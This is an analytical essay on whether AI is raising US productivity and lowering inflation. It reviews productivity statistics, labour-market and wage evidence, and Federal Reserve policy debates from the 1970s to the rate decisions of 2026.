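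### What the official statistics show

Statisticians divide growth in output per hour into several parts:

labour productivity growth = TFP growth + effect of more capital per hour + effect of a more skilled workforce

Buying computers can raise labour productivity even if firms use them no better than their old ones. Total factor productivity (TFP) is closer to what most people mean by a technological improvement, but short-run figures need adjusting for how hard firms are using their staff and machines.

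With that correction, US TFP growth has averaged 1.11% a year since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to the St. Louis Fed. The historical average is 1.23%. Over the four quarters to the end of 2025, TFP grew by only 0.32%. These figures show no visible acceleration, though growth might have been even lower without AI.

Labour productivity grew faster, by 2.5% over the same four quarters, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, which reprinted the official release. The difference of about two percentage points must come mostly from more capital per worker, changes in the workforce and fuller use of existing capacity.

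These averages depend heavily on the starting date. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, calculates that labour productivity grew by 2.7% a year from the beginning of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* puts growth up to the same quarter at 2.0% a year since the end of 2019 and 1.3% since the beginning of 2021. Productivity jumped in 2020, when many low-paid service workers lost their jobs, and fell in 2022. Batten's period begins just after that fall, so some of the 2.7% growth is a recovery.

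US output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the latest quarter, the third of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Forecasters had expected 2.8%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). The table shows how much recent figures have changed between quarters and between releases.

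| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Source of later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.3% | 4.1% | Batten |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% | Musalem |
| First quarter of 2026 | | 0.8% | Musalem |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% | 24/7 Wall St. |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | | |

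Because quarterly productivity growth is reported at an annual rate, revising one quarter by one percentage point changes growth over the year by only about a quarter of a point. But revisions to several quarters can add up if they go in the same direction. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged. Together with the new figure for the fourth quarter, these revisions raised estimated average productivity growth in the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

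Productivity rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is up from a weak 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but it only matches the average since 1947, according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

Productivity affects inflation mainly through unit labour costs. These fell at an annual rate of 0.7% in the third quarter of 2026, which implies that hourly pay rose by about 2.9%. At the end of 2025 they were rising at a 4.4% rate, because pay grew by 6.3% and productivity by much less. If unit labour costs kept falling, that would be strong evidence that the supply channel was working. But core PCE inflation was still 3.3% in October, so firms' other costs, their profit margins or both must have been rising faster than their labour costs.

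Manufacturers did not share in the improvement. Their productivity rose by just 0.3% in the third quarter, and their unit labour costs rose by 2.7%. This is consistent with AI helping mainly in offices, but also with many other explanations.

### A demand boom can look like higher productivity

The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. wrote that the 3.6% figure gave the Fed room to cut interest rates. However, GDP grew at a 4.3% rate in the same quarter (Brown, 2026), and productivity usually rises when output does.

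Firms keep most of their staff when business is slow because hiring and training are expensive. A shop with ten assistants and few customers still pays all ten. If sales rise by 5%, the same assistants serve more people and output per hour rises by 5% without any new technology. Once they're fully occupied, the shop has to hire to serve more customers, and output per hour stops rising.

The US figures fit this pattern. In the third quarter of 2025, business output grew at a rate of 5.4% and hours by only 0.5%. The Productivity Institute attributes that year's productivity gains to strong output with little growth in hours, and notes that few firms had adopted AI widely. When GDP growth fell to 0.2% in the fourth quarter, productivity growth fell too.

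AI investment and share-price gains raise spending, which firms at first meet with their existing staff, so measured productivity rises. A central bank could mistake this result of the demand channel for evidence that the supply channel had arrived, and set its policy rate too low. The weak TFP figures are a useful warning because they remove an estimate of the productivity gained by working existing staff harder. But the correction relies largely on hours per worker, so it can miss salaried staff who work harder without recording more hours.

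### The odds of a high-growth period

Statistical models can help separate a lasting change from a few good quarters. Musalem said in May 2026 that St. Louis Fed staff estimated a 25% probability that the United States was in a high-growth regime, based on data up to the first quarter.

The staff used a method that James Kahn and Robert Rich published in 2007. It assumes that the economy rarely switches between two regimes, one with fast average productivity growth and one with slow. Nobody can observe the regime, so the model calculates how well recent data fit each one. It uses wages and consumption as well as productivity, because all three should grow at the same rate in the long run. Data on hours worked help to remove the effects of the business cycle.

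A simplified version of the model shows why the probability changes slowly. Suppose productivity grows by 3% a year in the fast regime and 1.5% in the slow one, and quarterly figures typically differ from the regime's average by 3 percentage points. A reading of 3.6% is only about 1.25 times as likely in the fast regime as in the slow one. If the probability of being in the fast regime starts at 25%, the figures for the second and third quarters of 2026 would raise it to about 29%. A full year at 3.6% would raise it to 45%, and two years to about two thirds. These figures are illustrative, and the real model could react faster because it uses more data.

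The Bulletin's 0.5-point rise in average growth is a smaller change and would take much longer to detect. With the same noise and no other data, detecting it with confidence would require decades of quarterly figures. A central bank that waited for statistical proof would wait through several business cycles.

The AI boom may also weaken the model's assumptions. If households spend more because AI shares have risen, the trend may look faster in consumption data even if the share prices are a bubble. If AI moves income from workers to owners, the trend may look slower in wage data than it is. The model's two regimes also come from past data, so neither represents growth faster than any in that data.

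Even a correct answer about the present regime wouldn't settle how long it will last, which largely determines the effect on r-star.

### Gains that the statistics could miss

The productivity J-curve is one reason real gains might not appear in the figures yet. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day. It assigns five of them to reorganise its data and retrain colleagues for AI. Output falls to 95 units while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 5%. But the five are producing a better-organised firm, which statisticians mostly don't count as investment.

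When the five return to their old jobs and the firm makes 110 units, measured productivity rises by 16% from its low point. That figure overstates the improvement because part of the rise is the return on an earlier investment that the statistics left out.

These effects can be large. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, estimated that including unmeasured investment connected with computers and software made the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 15.9% higher than the official figure. Growth figures are less distorted than levels, however. If firms spend 1% of GDP on this kind of reorganisation every year, that lowers measured output by the same proportion each year and doesn't change its growth rate. The statistics understate growth only while that spending is rising as a share of output, as it probably is now.

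Correcting for this would not necessarily improve the inflation outlook. A reorganised database doesn't meet today's demand for phones, and the people who build it aren't making phones. Early in the J-curve, the weaker official figure may therefore be a better guide to price pressure than the true one. Unmeasured quality improvements, such as those Goldman suspects in AI subscriptions, however, do make measured inflation too high.

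Slow-growing sectors can also limit the gain for a long time. Suppose a fast sector makes up 20% of the economy and becomes 10% more productive each year, while everything else improves by 1%. Average growth is 2.8%. If prices in the fast sector fall and people don't buy much more of what it sells, its share of spending shrinks. Once it makes up 10% of the economy, average growth is 1.9%, although neither sector has slowed down. The economist William Baumol described this effect in 1967. Musalem adds that the reverse happens if the two sectors' products are substitutes, because customers move to the one that is getting cheaper.

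AI might avoid this problem if it spreads to health care, education and other large services that have been slow to improve. The early experiments found gains in programming and customer service, which are a much smaller part of the economy.

### Comparisons between countries and industries

Aldasoro and colleagues see signs in cross-country data that some productivity gains may already be appearing. Countries with higher AI preparedness scores in 2023 had faster labour productivity growth over the next two years. The timing fits an effect of AI, but, as with investment, good digital networks and skilled workers could explain the link without it. It would help to check whether the same countries were already growing faster before 2023.

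The comparison also uses labour productivity rather than TFP, so the faster business investment in high-scoring countries could account for some of the result. So could a strong cyclical upswing in the United States or a fall in hours worked elsewhere. Two years is a short time for a technology that many firms were still trying out.

Some US industry data look more impressive at first. Spiegel (2026), in *SF FedViews*, identifies four knowledge-intensive sectors with many AI-related job advertisements: information, advanced manufacturing, finance, and professional and technical services. These sectors made up 26.3% of US output in the third quarter of 2025 but accounted for half of output growth, so they grew almost three times as fast as the rest of the economy.

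But these figures measure output rather than output per hour, and the group includes firms that sell AI and equipment for it, not only firms that use it. When a chip factory grows by filling more orders from data centres, that growth is part of the demand channel. A fairer test of the supply channel would exclude the companies that build AI and compare productivity among the firms that use it.

Aldasoro and colleagues separately compare US industries, using the share of data scientists among employees to measure exposure to AI. This comparison covers employment, not productivity. The measure is also rough, because a law firm whose staff all use chatbots may employ no data scientists, while an online advertiser may have employed dozens since long before ChatGPT.

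## What jobs, wages and company statements show

The Bulletin uses the comparison of US industries as part of its evidence for the displacement channel, which could lower inflation even if AI never raised productivity much. There is some evidence of job losses, mostly among young people, and of growing fear of job loss. The evidence that either has slowed the growth of pay or spending is much weaker.

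### Jobs in exposed industries and countries

Aldasoro and colleagues write that employment in US industries with many data scientists grew about 0.8 percentage points less than in other industries between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, after adjusting only for each industry's initial size. But their chart and the exposure and employment figures behind it start in the third quarter of 2024, so the shortfall may have built up over one year rather than two.

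They also compare countries by AI preparedness score. Between 2023 and 2025, unemployment rose by 0.75 percentage points in countries with high scores and stayed flat in those with low scores.

Neither comparison rules out causes unrelated to AI. Many of the high-scoring countries are rich and raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, and higher rates reduce employment only after a delay. Technology firms, which employ many data scientists, hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Employers may also have wanted fewer people with particular skills for other reasons. The preparedness scores date from 2023, so they can't show whether firms have since used AI to replace workers.

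### Young workers in payroll data

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

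Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

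The economists tested several rival explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed and adjusting for other differences.

| Adjustment | Employment gap, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap, but the test is weak. Its measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, whereas AI mainly affects office work. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is better evidence against interest rates as the explanation.

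Over-hiring explains more of the history. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to other occupations by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, so a little under half of the fall reversed the pandemic boom. But that reversal was complete by November 2022, and the gap has grown by roughly 18 points since. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations changes little.

Education is the hardest factor to rule out. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the remainder is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Or AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

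In other data, the fall is smaller or starts earlier. In the American Community Survey, which is large and national, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 in the payroll sample. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) finds that postings in exposed occupations began to fall behind before ChatGPT came out and stopped losing ground after 2023. Within those occupations, postings for junior and senior staff moved roughly in parallel. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the early stages* describes work by Iscenko and Curto Millet, who also found that postings turned down in 2022 and thought that rising interest rates fitted the timing better than AI did.

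Even the larger estimate is modest for the economy as a whole. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. If those jobs had grown as fast as the others, total employment would be at most about 1.2% higher. If the true gap is a sixth as large, as the national survey suggests, that figure falls to 0.2%.

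### What executives say and what firms have done

Aldasoro and colleagues write in the Bulletin that nearly 80% of firms indicated plans to automate more and replace labour. The figure comes from *AI impacts on firms*, an unpublished 2026 study by Kansal and Rungcharoenkitkul. They used a large language model to read transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, and record whether a company mentioned using AI, becoming more productive through it or needing less labour.

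The 80% figure is doubtful, though the rising trend is more believable. The labels on the accompanying chart stop at 60%, as they do on the same chart in the BIS annual report, which says only that more firms are signalling an intention to automate. The category is also broader than "plans" suggests, because it includes any "actual or potential reduction in labour input due to AI or automation". A warehouse company that talks about conveyor belts might count.

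Executives also have reasons to talk about AI that have little to do with staffing. Mint's *AI risk is dominating conference calls, shakes markets* (2026) reported that in February 2026 investors were selling shares in any company they thought AI might harm. An executive at such a company gains by sounding ready to automate, and nobody holds the company to a specific staffing number. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) examined 490,000 calls and found about 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity were about the future, compared with about three quarters of other sentences on productivity.

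Surveys of what firms have already done find much less. In August 2026, 61% of service firms in the New York area were using AI, according to the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). Of those firms, 4% had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, up from 1% a year before. Another 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, but 13% had hired more, and over a third had retrained staff. These are shares of firms, not workers, so changes at one large employer could outweigh those at many small ones. Among service firms with AI, the median share of workers using it was only 17%, so the effects could still grow considerably.

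European results are similar. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), which two of the Bulletin's authors co-wrote, finds that AI raised output per worker in European firms without replacing labour in the short run. Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026) reports on a European Central Bank study in which firms that used AI to cut labour costs hired less and laid off more, but only 15% of firms using AI gave cutting labour costs as a motive. Bloomberg (2026) reported that about a fifth of Swiss companies told their central bank they needed fewer staff because of AI, though most of these needed only slightly fewer.

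Firms expect more job cuts. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that about 90% of firms in several countries saw no effect from AI on employment over the past three years, but only about 60% expect none over the next three. US executives expect AI to reduce their workforce by 1.2% in that time and raise productivity by 2.25%, according to AI News. Together, those forecasts imply output growth of only about 1%. If nobody who lost a job found another, output would end up about 1.2% below potential, and Taylor's rule would lower the policy rate by 0.6 percentage points. If everyone who lost a job found equally productive work elsewhere, there would be no output gap and no reason to cut the rate.

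### When the unemployed can't fill the vacancies

Whether displaced workers can find other work also determines what an unemployment figure means. Suppose 1.5% of workers leave or lose their jobs each month and 30% of the unemployed find one. Unemployment settles where the two flows are equal:

unemployment rate = 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 30) = 4.8%

Now suppose that AI changes which skills employers want. A firm that needs an experienced engineer to supervise AI agents can't fill the post with a laid-off call-centre worker. If only 25% of the unemployed find a job each month, even though there are as many vacancies as before, the unemployment rate settles at 5.7%. This is a 0.9-point rise in the natural rate of unemployment, because extra spending would not bring unemployment back down for long. Firms would compete for the same scarce engineers and bid up their pay.

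The right interest-rate response to the 0.75-point rise in unemployment in the high-scoring countries depends on whether weak demand or mismatch caused it. By a common rule of thumb, output is about 2% below potential for each point of unemployment above the natural rate. If weak demand caused the whole rise, it put output about 1.5% below potential, and Taylor's rule would lower the policy rate by 0.75 points. If mismatch caused the whole rise, it created no extra slack and gives no reason to cut rates.

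Vacancies can help distinguish weak demand from a growing mismatch between workers and jobs. When demand is weak, employers advertise fewer jobs as unemployment rises. When mismatch grows, vacancies stay high because employers can't fill them. Aldasoro and colleagues report that vacancies and unemployment have a steeper relationship in countries where AI adoption is more advanced, which they consider consistent with mismatch.

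But a steeper relationship means vacancies change more for each point of unemployment, whereas a higher natural rate should appear as more vacancies at the same level of unemployment. The relationship also tends to be steep wherever labour is scarce, with or without AI. Low hiring of young people is also inconclusive, since firms may lack demand for their products or young applicants may lack the experience firms now want.

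### Pay and bargaining power

If AI were holding down inflation by displacing workers, pay should be growing more slowly where AI can do more of the work, but so far it isn't. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis finds that average weekly wages have risen by 8.5% since autumn 2022 in the 10% of US industries most exposed to AI, compared with 7.5% nationally. In computer systems design, wages rose by 16.7%, although employment fell by 5%. Across 205 occupations, he finds no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth.

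Part of the faster pay growth may come from changes in who is on the payroll. If a firm has eight senior staff on $100,000 and two juniors on $50,000, average pay is $90,000. If the juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises by 11% without anyone getting a raise, while the wage bill falls.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid much of this problem by following people who stayed at the same firm. Their inflation-adjusted base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but the differences were small and not specific to young workers. Starting pay for young recruits was not clearly linked to exposure. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that AI affects and which employers may cut first.

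Davis does find that in occupations where experienced workers earn no more than beginners, a typical increase in AI exposure is associated with wage growth that is 0.28 percentage points lower. In occupations where experience raises pay a lot, the same increase is associated with wage growth about 0.2 points higher. AI may therefore be changing whose pay rises fastest without much changing the average, and firms' prices depend on the average.

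Workers' confidence may be an early sign of where pay is heading. *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, 2026) uses a national survey of about 1,300 household heads. The share of workers worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% a year later, and 60% expected layoffs or fewer jobs in their industry.

Workers who strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive had a 14% chance of saying they were more likely to ask for a raise because of it. The chance was 3.1% for workers who were neutral on whether AI had made them more productive. About a fifth of that neutral group feared for their jobs. Those who strongly agreed made up only 6% of workers exposed to AI, so their demands can't add much to overall pay growth.

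Americans' confidence that they could find a new job if they lost theirs fell in December 2025 to its lowest level since the New York Fed began asking in 2013, according to Reuters' *US consumers more concerned about job market* (2026). Households earning under $100,000 drove the decline. AI affects many better-paid office jobs, so this pattern suggests that something besides AI was also worrying people.

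### Whether households expect to be richer or poorer

In the St. Louis Fed's simulation, households spend more because they expect AI to raise their incomes, whereas in Fornaro and Wolf's, workers spend less because automation has already reduced theirs. Household surveys could help choose between the two accounts, but most ask about jobs, careers or productivity rather than AI's effect on income.

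Most workers seem to expect little change for themselves. In a survey by the Philadelphia Fed (2026), employed people tended to agree that AI was affecting the job market but disagree that it was affecting their own job or career. *It's You, Not Me* (Akana, 2026) reports that the exceptions were mainly executives and people in information, professional and business services. The Washington Times (2026) reported that, in the Federal Reserve's household survey, people who used AI at work were more likely to expect career benefits than to fear replacement, but only one in four workers used it.

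Employees in the survey of executives and workers expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 0.92% over three years and employment by 0.5%. Even if the whole productivity gain went to workers, it would raise pay by only about 0.3% a year, far too little to start a spending boom.

Fear of losing work to AI doesn't appear to have made people save more, either. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* finds that workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year. High prices account for some of this. Among workers who could afford less than the year before, 35% expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11% of other workers.

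Spending can still fall when the saving rate does. Someone who earns $4,000 a month and saves 10% spends $3,600. If their pay falls to $3,600 and their saving rate to 5%, they spend $3,420. The survey measures only the share of income people expect to save, so its results weaken the case for precautionary saving but don't show whether worried workers will spend less.

These answers fit neither simulation well, because few workers expect AI to make them rich and few have lost income to it so far. Optimism about AI probably affects spending mainly through share prices. As a rough comparison, if the missing young workers would have earned 60% of average pay, and pay makes up 60% of GDP, their lost wages come to about 0.4% of GDP on the payroll data and less than 0.1% on the national survey. The lowest estimate of extra spending from a year's share gains was about 0.25% of GDP. Displacement could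 offset that much extra spending on the payroll data, but would offset only a small part of it on the national survey.

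## How central banks have judged technology booms, from the 1970s to 2026

A central bank has to set its interest rate before anyone knows whether the spending from rising share prices outweighs the wages lost to AI. The Fed has twice had to judge productivity growth while it was changing. It made a serious mistake in the 1970s and did much better in the 1990s, and its officials cite both episodes when they argue about AI.

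### Overestimated growth in the 1970s

US productivity growth fell from nearly 3% a year before 1973 to little more than 1% afterwards. The slowdown had no obvious cause, and economists took years to accept that it would last. Meanwhile, many kept estimating potential output by extending something close to the old trend. If potential output rises by 2.5% a year and the central bank assumes 3.5%, its overestimate grows from about 1% after one year to about 4% after four.

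Officials in the early 1970s also treated an unemployment rate of about 4% as full employment, but later estimates of the natural rate for those years are nearer 6%. The usual rule of thumb is that each point of unemployment corresponds to two points of output, so that mistake alone made the economy look 4% further below potential than it was.

The economist Athanasios Orphanides worked out how much this mattered while he was at the Fed, in papers such as *The Quest for Prosperity without Inflation* (2003). He used the estimates policymakers had at the time instead of later revisions. In the 1975 recession, those estimates put output more than 10% below potential, while later figures put it about 5% below. Under Taylor's rule, overestimating the shortfall by five percentage points lowers the recommended policy rate by 2.5 points.

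When Orphanides put the estimates available at the time into Taylor's rule, he got interest rates close to those the Fed set. Revised estimates produced much higher rates. If he is right, the Fed followed a fairly sensible rule with bad inputs, and a better rule would not have helped much unless it relied less on those inputs.

Other economists put less weight on the data. Taylor objected that politics had influenced the official estimates of potential output and that serious analysts discounted them. President Nixon pressed the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, for easier money before the 1972 election. Musalem adds that policymakers blamed inflation on oil shocks and other forces that had little to do with monetary policy. These explanations fit together quite well, because a central bank that believes output is 10% below potential will look for causes of inflation other than demand.

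Consumer price inflation passed 14% in 1980. The Fed under Paul Volcker brought it down with a policy rate that came close to 20%, and unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982. Musalem stresses that because people no longer trusted the Fed to control inflation, borrowers paid high real interest rates for years after inflation began to fall.

Orphanides and John Williams, who later ran the New York Fed, proposed a rule for central banks that don't trust their own estimates of r-star or the natural rate of unemployment. It adjusts the previous policy rate in response to inflation and to changes in unemployment, so it needs neither estimate. A central bank using it in an AI boom wouldn't have to know how far potential output had risen. But the rule would do worse than Taylor's when the estimates happened to be good.

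Counting on growth from AI today would be a different mistake from the one policymakers made in the 1970s, though both leave the policy rate too low. Policymakers then extended a trend that had been real for more than two decades but had just ended, whereas the growth expected from AI doesn't yet appear in the statistics.

### Greenspan's decision in the 1990s

By autumn 1996, US unemployment was a little over 5%, lower than most forecasters thought the economy could sustain, and several Fed officials wanted to raise rates. The chair, Alan Greenspan, resisted. Official figures showed weak productivity growth, but he thought profits were evidence against those figures.

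If pay rises by 4% a year and measured productivity by 1%, unit labour costs rise by 3%. Firms that raise prices by only 2% should then see their margins shrink. But American firms' profits were rising, so Greenspan concluded that they were producing more per hour than the statistics showed. Later revisions to the data largely supported his conclusion.

The same test gives no such result in 2026. Private-sector pay rose 3.3% in the year to June, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September, the record of the committee that sets US interest rates. Productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, so unit labour costs were rising by a little over 1%. Core PCE prices rose 3.3%. In his August speech at the Fed's Jackson Hole conference, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) said that profits at S&P 500 companies had grown more than 20% in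 a year. But when prices rise faster than labour costs, margins can widen without a hidden gain in productivity.

Greenspan's Fed set tighter policy during the 1990s productivity boom than people suggest when they cite it as a precedent for low rates. It kept the policy rate at 5.25% for most of 1996, raised it to 5.5% in March 1997 and left it there until September 1998. Over the same period, underlying inflation fell from around 3% towards 2%. A policy rate of 5.5% is 2.5% in real terms when inflation is 3%, and 3.5% when inflation is 2%, so policy became tighter even though the Fed barely changed its rate. Economists call this approach "opportunistic disinflation", in which the central bank keeps inflation down once good luck has lowered it, but doesn't cause a recession to lower it.

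Fed governor Laurence Meyer and Richmond Fed president Al Broaddus emphasised that faster productivity growth also raises r-star. On this view, rates should be higher during a productivity boom even if the boom lowers firms' costs.

Taylor's rule can show how far the Fed had in effect accepted this. With inflation at 2% and no output gap, the rule gives a policy rate of 5.5% only if r-star is 3.5%, compared with the 2% Taylor originally assumed. If output was 1% above potential, the implied r-star is still 3%. Greenspan won the argument about whether to raise the policy rate, but by 1998 the real rate was about the level that Meyer and Broaddus's reasoning implied.

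The Fed cut its interest rate by a quarter point three times between September and November 1998, to 4.75%, because of a financial crisis, not productivity. The crisis had spread from Asia to Russia and Brazil and brought down Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that owed large banks so much that its failure threatened them too. As the economy overheated and inflation rose, the Fed raised the rate six times between June 1999 and May 2000, to 6.5%.

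Technology shares began to collapse in March 2000, and a recession followed a year later, but productivity kept growing quickly until about 2004. Investors had been right about the technology even though they paid too much for internet shares. A central bank would have been wrong to take the crash as proof that the productivity gains were not real.

Other forces also helped Greenspan's Fed keep inflation low. Musalem lists a shrinking government deficit, lower military spending after the Cold War, more open trade and migration, and a deep recession in Asia that made commodities cheap. A rising dollar held down import prices as well. He says such forces are now absent or moving the other way.

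| | Late 1990s | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy rate | 5.25–5.5% | 3.75–4% |
| Core CPI inflation | Falling from about 3% towards 2% | About 2.8% and rising |
| Real policy rate, using core CPI | Above 3% by 1998 | About 1% |
| Trade | Barriers falling | New tariffs |
| Commodities | Cheap after the Asian crisis | Expensive after the war in Iran |
| Dollar | Rising | Fell between July and September |

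To match the real rate of the late 1990s, the Fed would need a policy rate of about 5.8%. Economists' estimates of the neutral real rate (r-star) just before the AI boom were well below those for the 1990s, so the same real rate would probably restrain the economy more now. In the 1990s, the Fed declined to tighten further when its policy was already fairly tight and inflation was falling. Even allowing for the lower r-star, neither condition held in 2026.

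### Warsh's case for lower rates

Six months before he became chair of the Fed in May 2026, Kevin Warsh called AI "a significant disinflationary force" in a Wall Street Journal column (Levin, 2026, *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*). If he is right, the Fed has more room to lower rates (Axios, *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*).

His speeches as chair support a stronger version of the argument. At Jackson Hole, Warsh pointed out that a central bank observes only activity and has to infer supply. A bank that assumes the economy can't grow faster than it has in the past will therefore mistake a supply boom for overheating, as Greenspan's colleagues nearly did. Investment in equipment and intangible assets such as software was growing by about 9% a year, the fastest since 2021, and Warsh attributed more than half of 2026's growth in business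 investment to AI. He called such investment the seed corn of future growth.

In November he suggested that AI could do more than earlier technologies because it might speed up the generation of ideas, and growth could then stay well above its long-run average (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). If so, statistical models based on past booms would be slow to detect this one. A central bank that waited for them to do so could keep people out of work to fight inflation that was about to fall.

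The word "stay" is a problem because r-star rises most when growth lasts. Warsh's most optimistic forecast for AI is therefore compatible with a higher policy rate. In his speeches as chair, he has not argued that AI's effect on potential output would be larger than its effect on r-star.

Warsh also did not ask for lower rates in 2026. Mueller (2026), in *Warsh's hawkish turn meets its skeptics*, reports that President Trump, who appointed Warsh, had often argued that prices were cooling enough to consider cuts, and that Warsh cast doubt on this at Jackson Hole. Warsh found that 54% of the 199 components of the PCE index had risen by more than 3% in a year, compared with 32% in the two decades before the pandemic. He said he would find it hard to describe financial conditions as restrictive and that the Fed's main focus should be prices.

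At a conference in Bangkok on 16 October, he went further, calling AI spending a "shock" that central bankers had to recognise. He said it was hitting demand before supply, the same sequence the BIS economists had described in July. ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026) adds that he still expected AI to make the country richer, though not smoothly.

Less than two weeks later he said he was not worried about an overheating economy. On 16 November, opening a Fed conference on productivity in San Francisco, he talked at more length than before about what could go wrong. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) describes three scenarios, which Warsh offered as illustrations and not as forecasts:

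- AI raises productivity, workers and owners both benefit, and growth stays above its long-run average with something close to full employment.
- Growth is again above average, but automation and slow job-matching push unemployment above the level consistent with full employment.
- Investors don't get the returns they expect, share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises.

Rugaber noticed that Warsh left out inflation, although many of Warsh's colleagues were blaming data centres for it. The speech sounds more cautious than the 2025 column, but the dangers Warsh chose would mostly call for lower rates. Of his three scenarios, the one in which AI investment fails gives the clearest argument for cutting rates. In the second, the argument depends on why people are unemployed, since lower rates do little for workers who lack the skills employers want. His colleagues were then discussing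 a fourth scenario, in which the boom continues and inflation spreads, which would call for higher rates.

### Musalem's reply

Musalem spoke in Reykjavík on 28 May, days after Warsh took over. He calls himself an optimist about AI and productivity, but he disagrees about what the Fed should do before the gains arrive. He argues that the demand is already here, in data centres, electricity, memory chips and shareholders' spending. He thinks the Fed should restrain it now and lower the policy rate later if productivity brings inflation down.

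Musalem's best argument is that restraining demand too much is easier to correct than waiting for productivity gains that never come. If the Fed restrains demand and the gains arrive, it can cut rates. If they don't arrive, it has at least kept inflation from building up. But if it waits for gains that never come, inflation stays high and people may stop believing in the 2% target, which is how the inflation of the 1970s became so damaging. Musalem thinks tolerating inflation now could raise it later even if productivity improves.

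This comparison understates the harm done by raising rates to resist demand. A rate rise takes a year or more to have its full effect, and a later cut can't restore the jobs people lost in between. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*, quotes a related objection from Paul Donovan of the bank UBS. He thinks the Fed can do little about AI demand, so offsetting it would take near-recessionary conditions in the parts of the economy that do respond to the Fed, such as housing and small business.

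Donovan probably underestimates the Fed's influence, now that AI companies borrow so much. In October, an index of AI shares fell by as much as 10%, and yields surged on the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Levin links the fall partly to worries about borrowing costs, and Warsh said September's rate rise had made investors choosier about technology. But worries about revenue also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the fall the Fed caused.

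Musalem also says that policy needs stronger evidence than his staff's 25% probability of a high-growth regime. But that probability could still justify a slightly lower rate. If knowing that the regime had changed would lower the right policy rate by one percentage point, a central bank that disliked errors in both directions equally would set its rate a quarter of a point lower at a 25% probability. Musalem can answer that the errors aren't equally bad after five years of inflation above target, and that lasting growth might not lower the right rate at all.

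### What the Fed did in 2026

Fox Business' *Warsh says Fed's main focus should be on prices* reports that the Fed left rates alone at its first five meetings of the year. It then raised them in September for the first time since 2023. According to The National (2026), Cleveland Fed president Beth Hammack had already voted for a rise in July, and two presidents without a vote that year, Jeffrey Schmid and Susan Collins, also wanted one.

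| Meeting ending | Decision | Policy rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| January to June (four meetings) | No change | 3.5–3.75% |
| 29 July | No change | 3.5–3.75% |
| 16 September | Up a quarter point, unanimously | 3.75–4% |
| 28 October | No change | 3.75–4% |

In *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, Warsh (2026) attributed the September rate rise to a strengthening economy and inflation that had been too high for too long. He also described productivity growth as strong, so believing in the supply channel did not stop him from raising rates.

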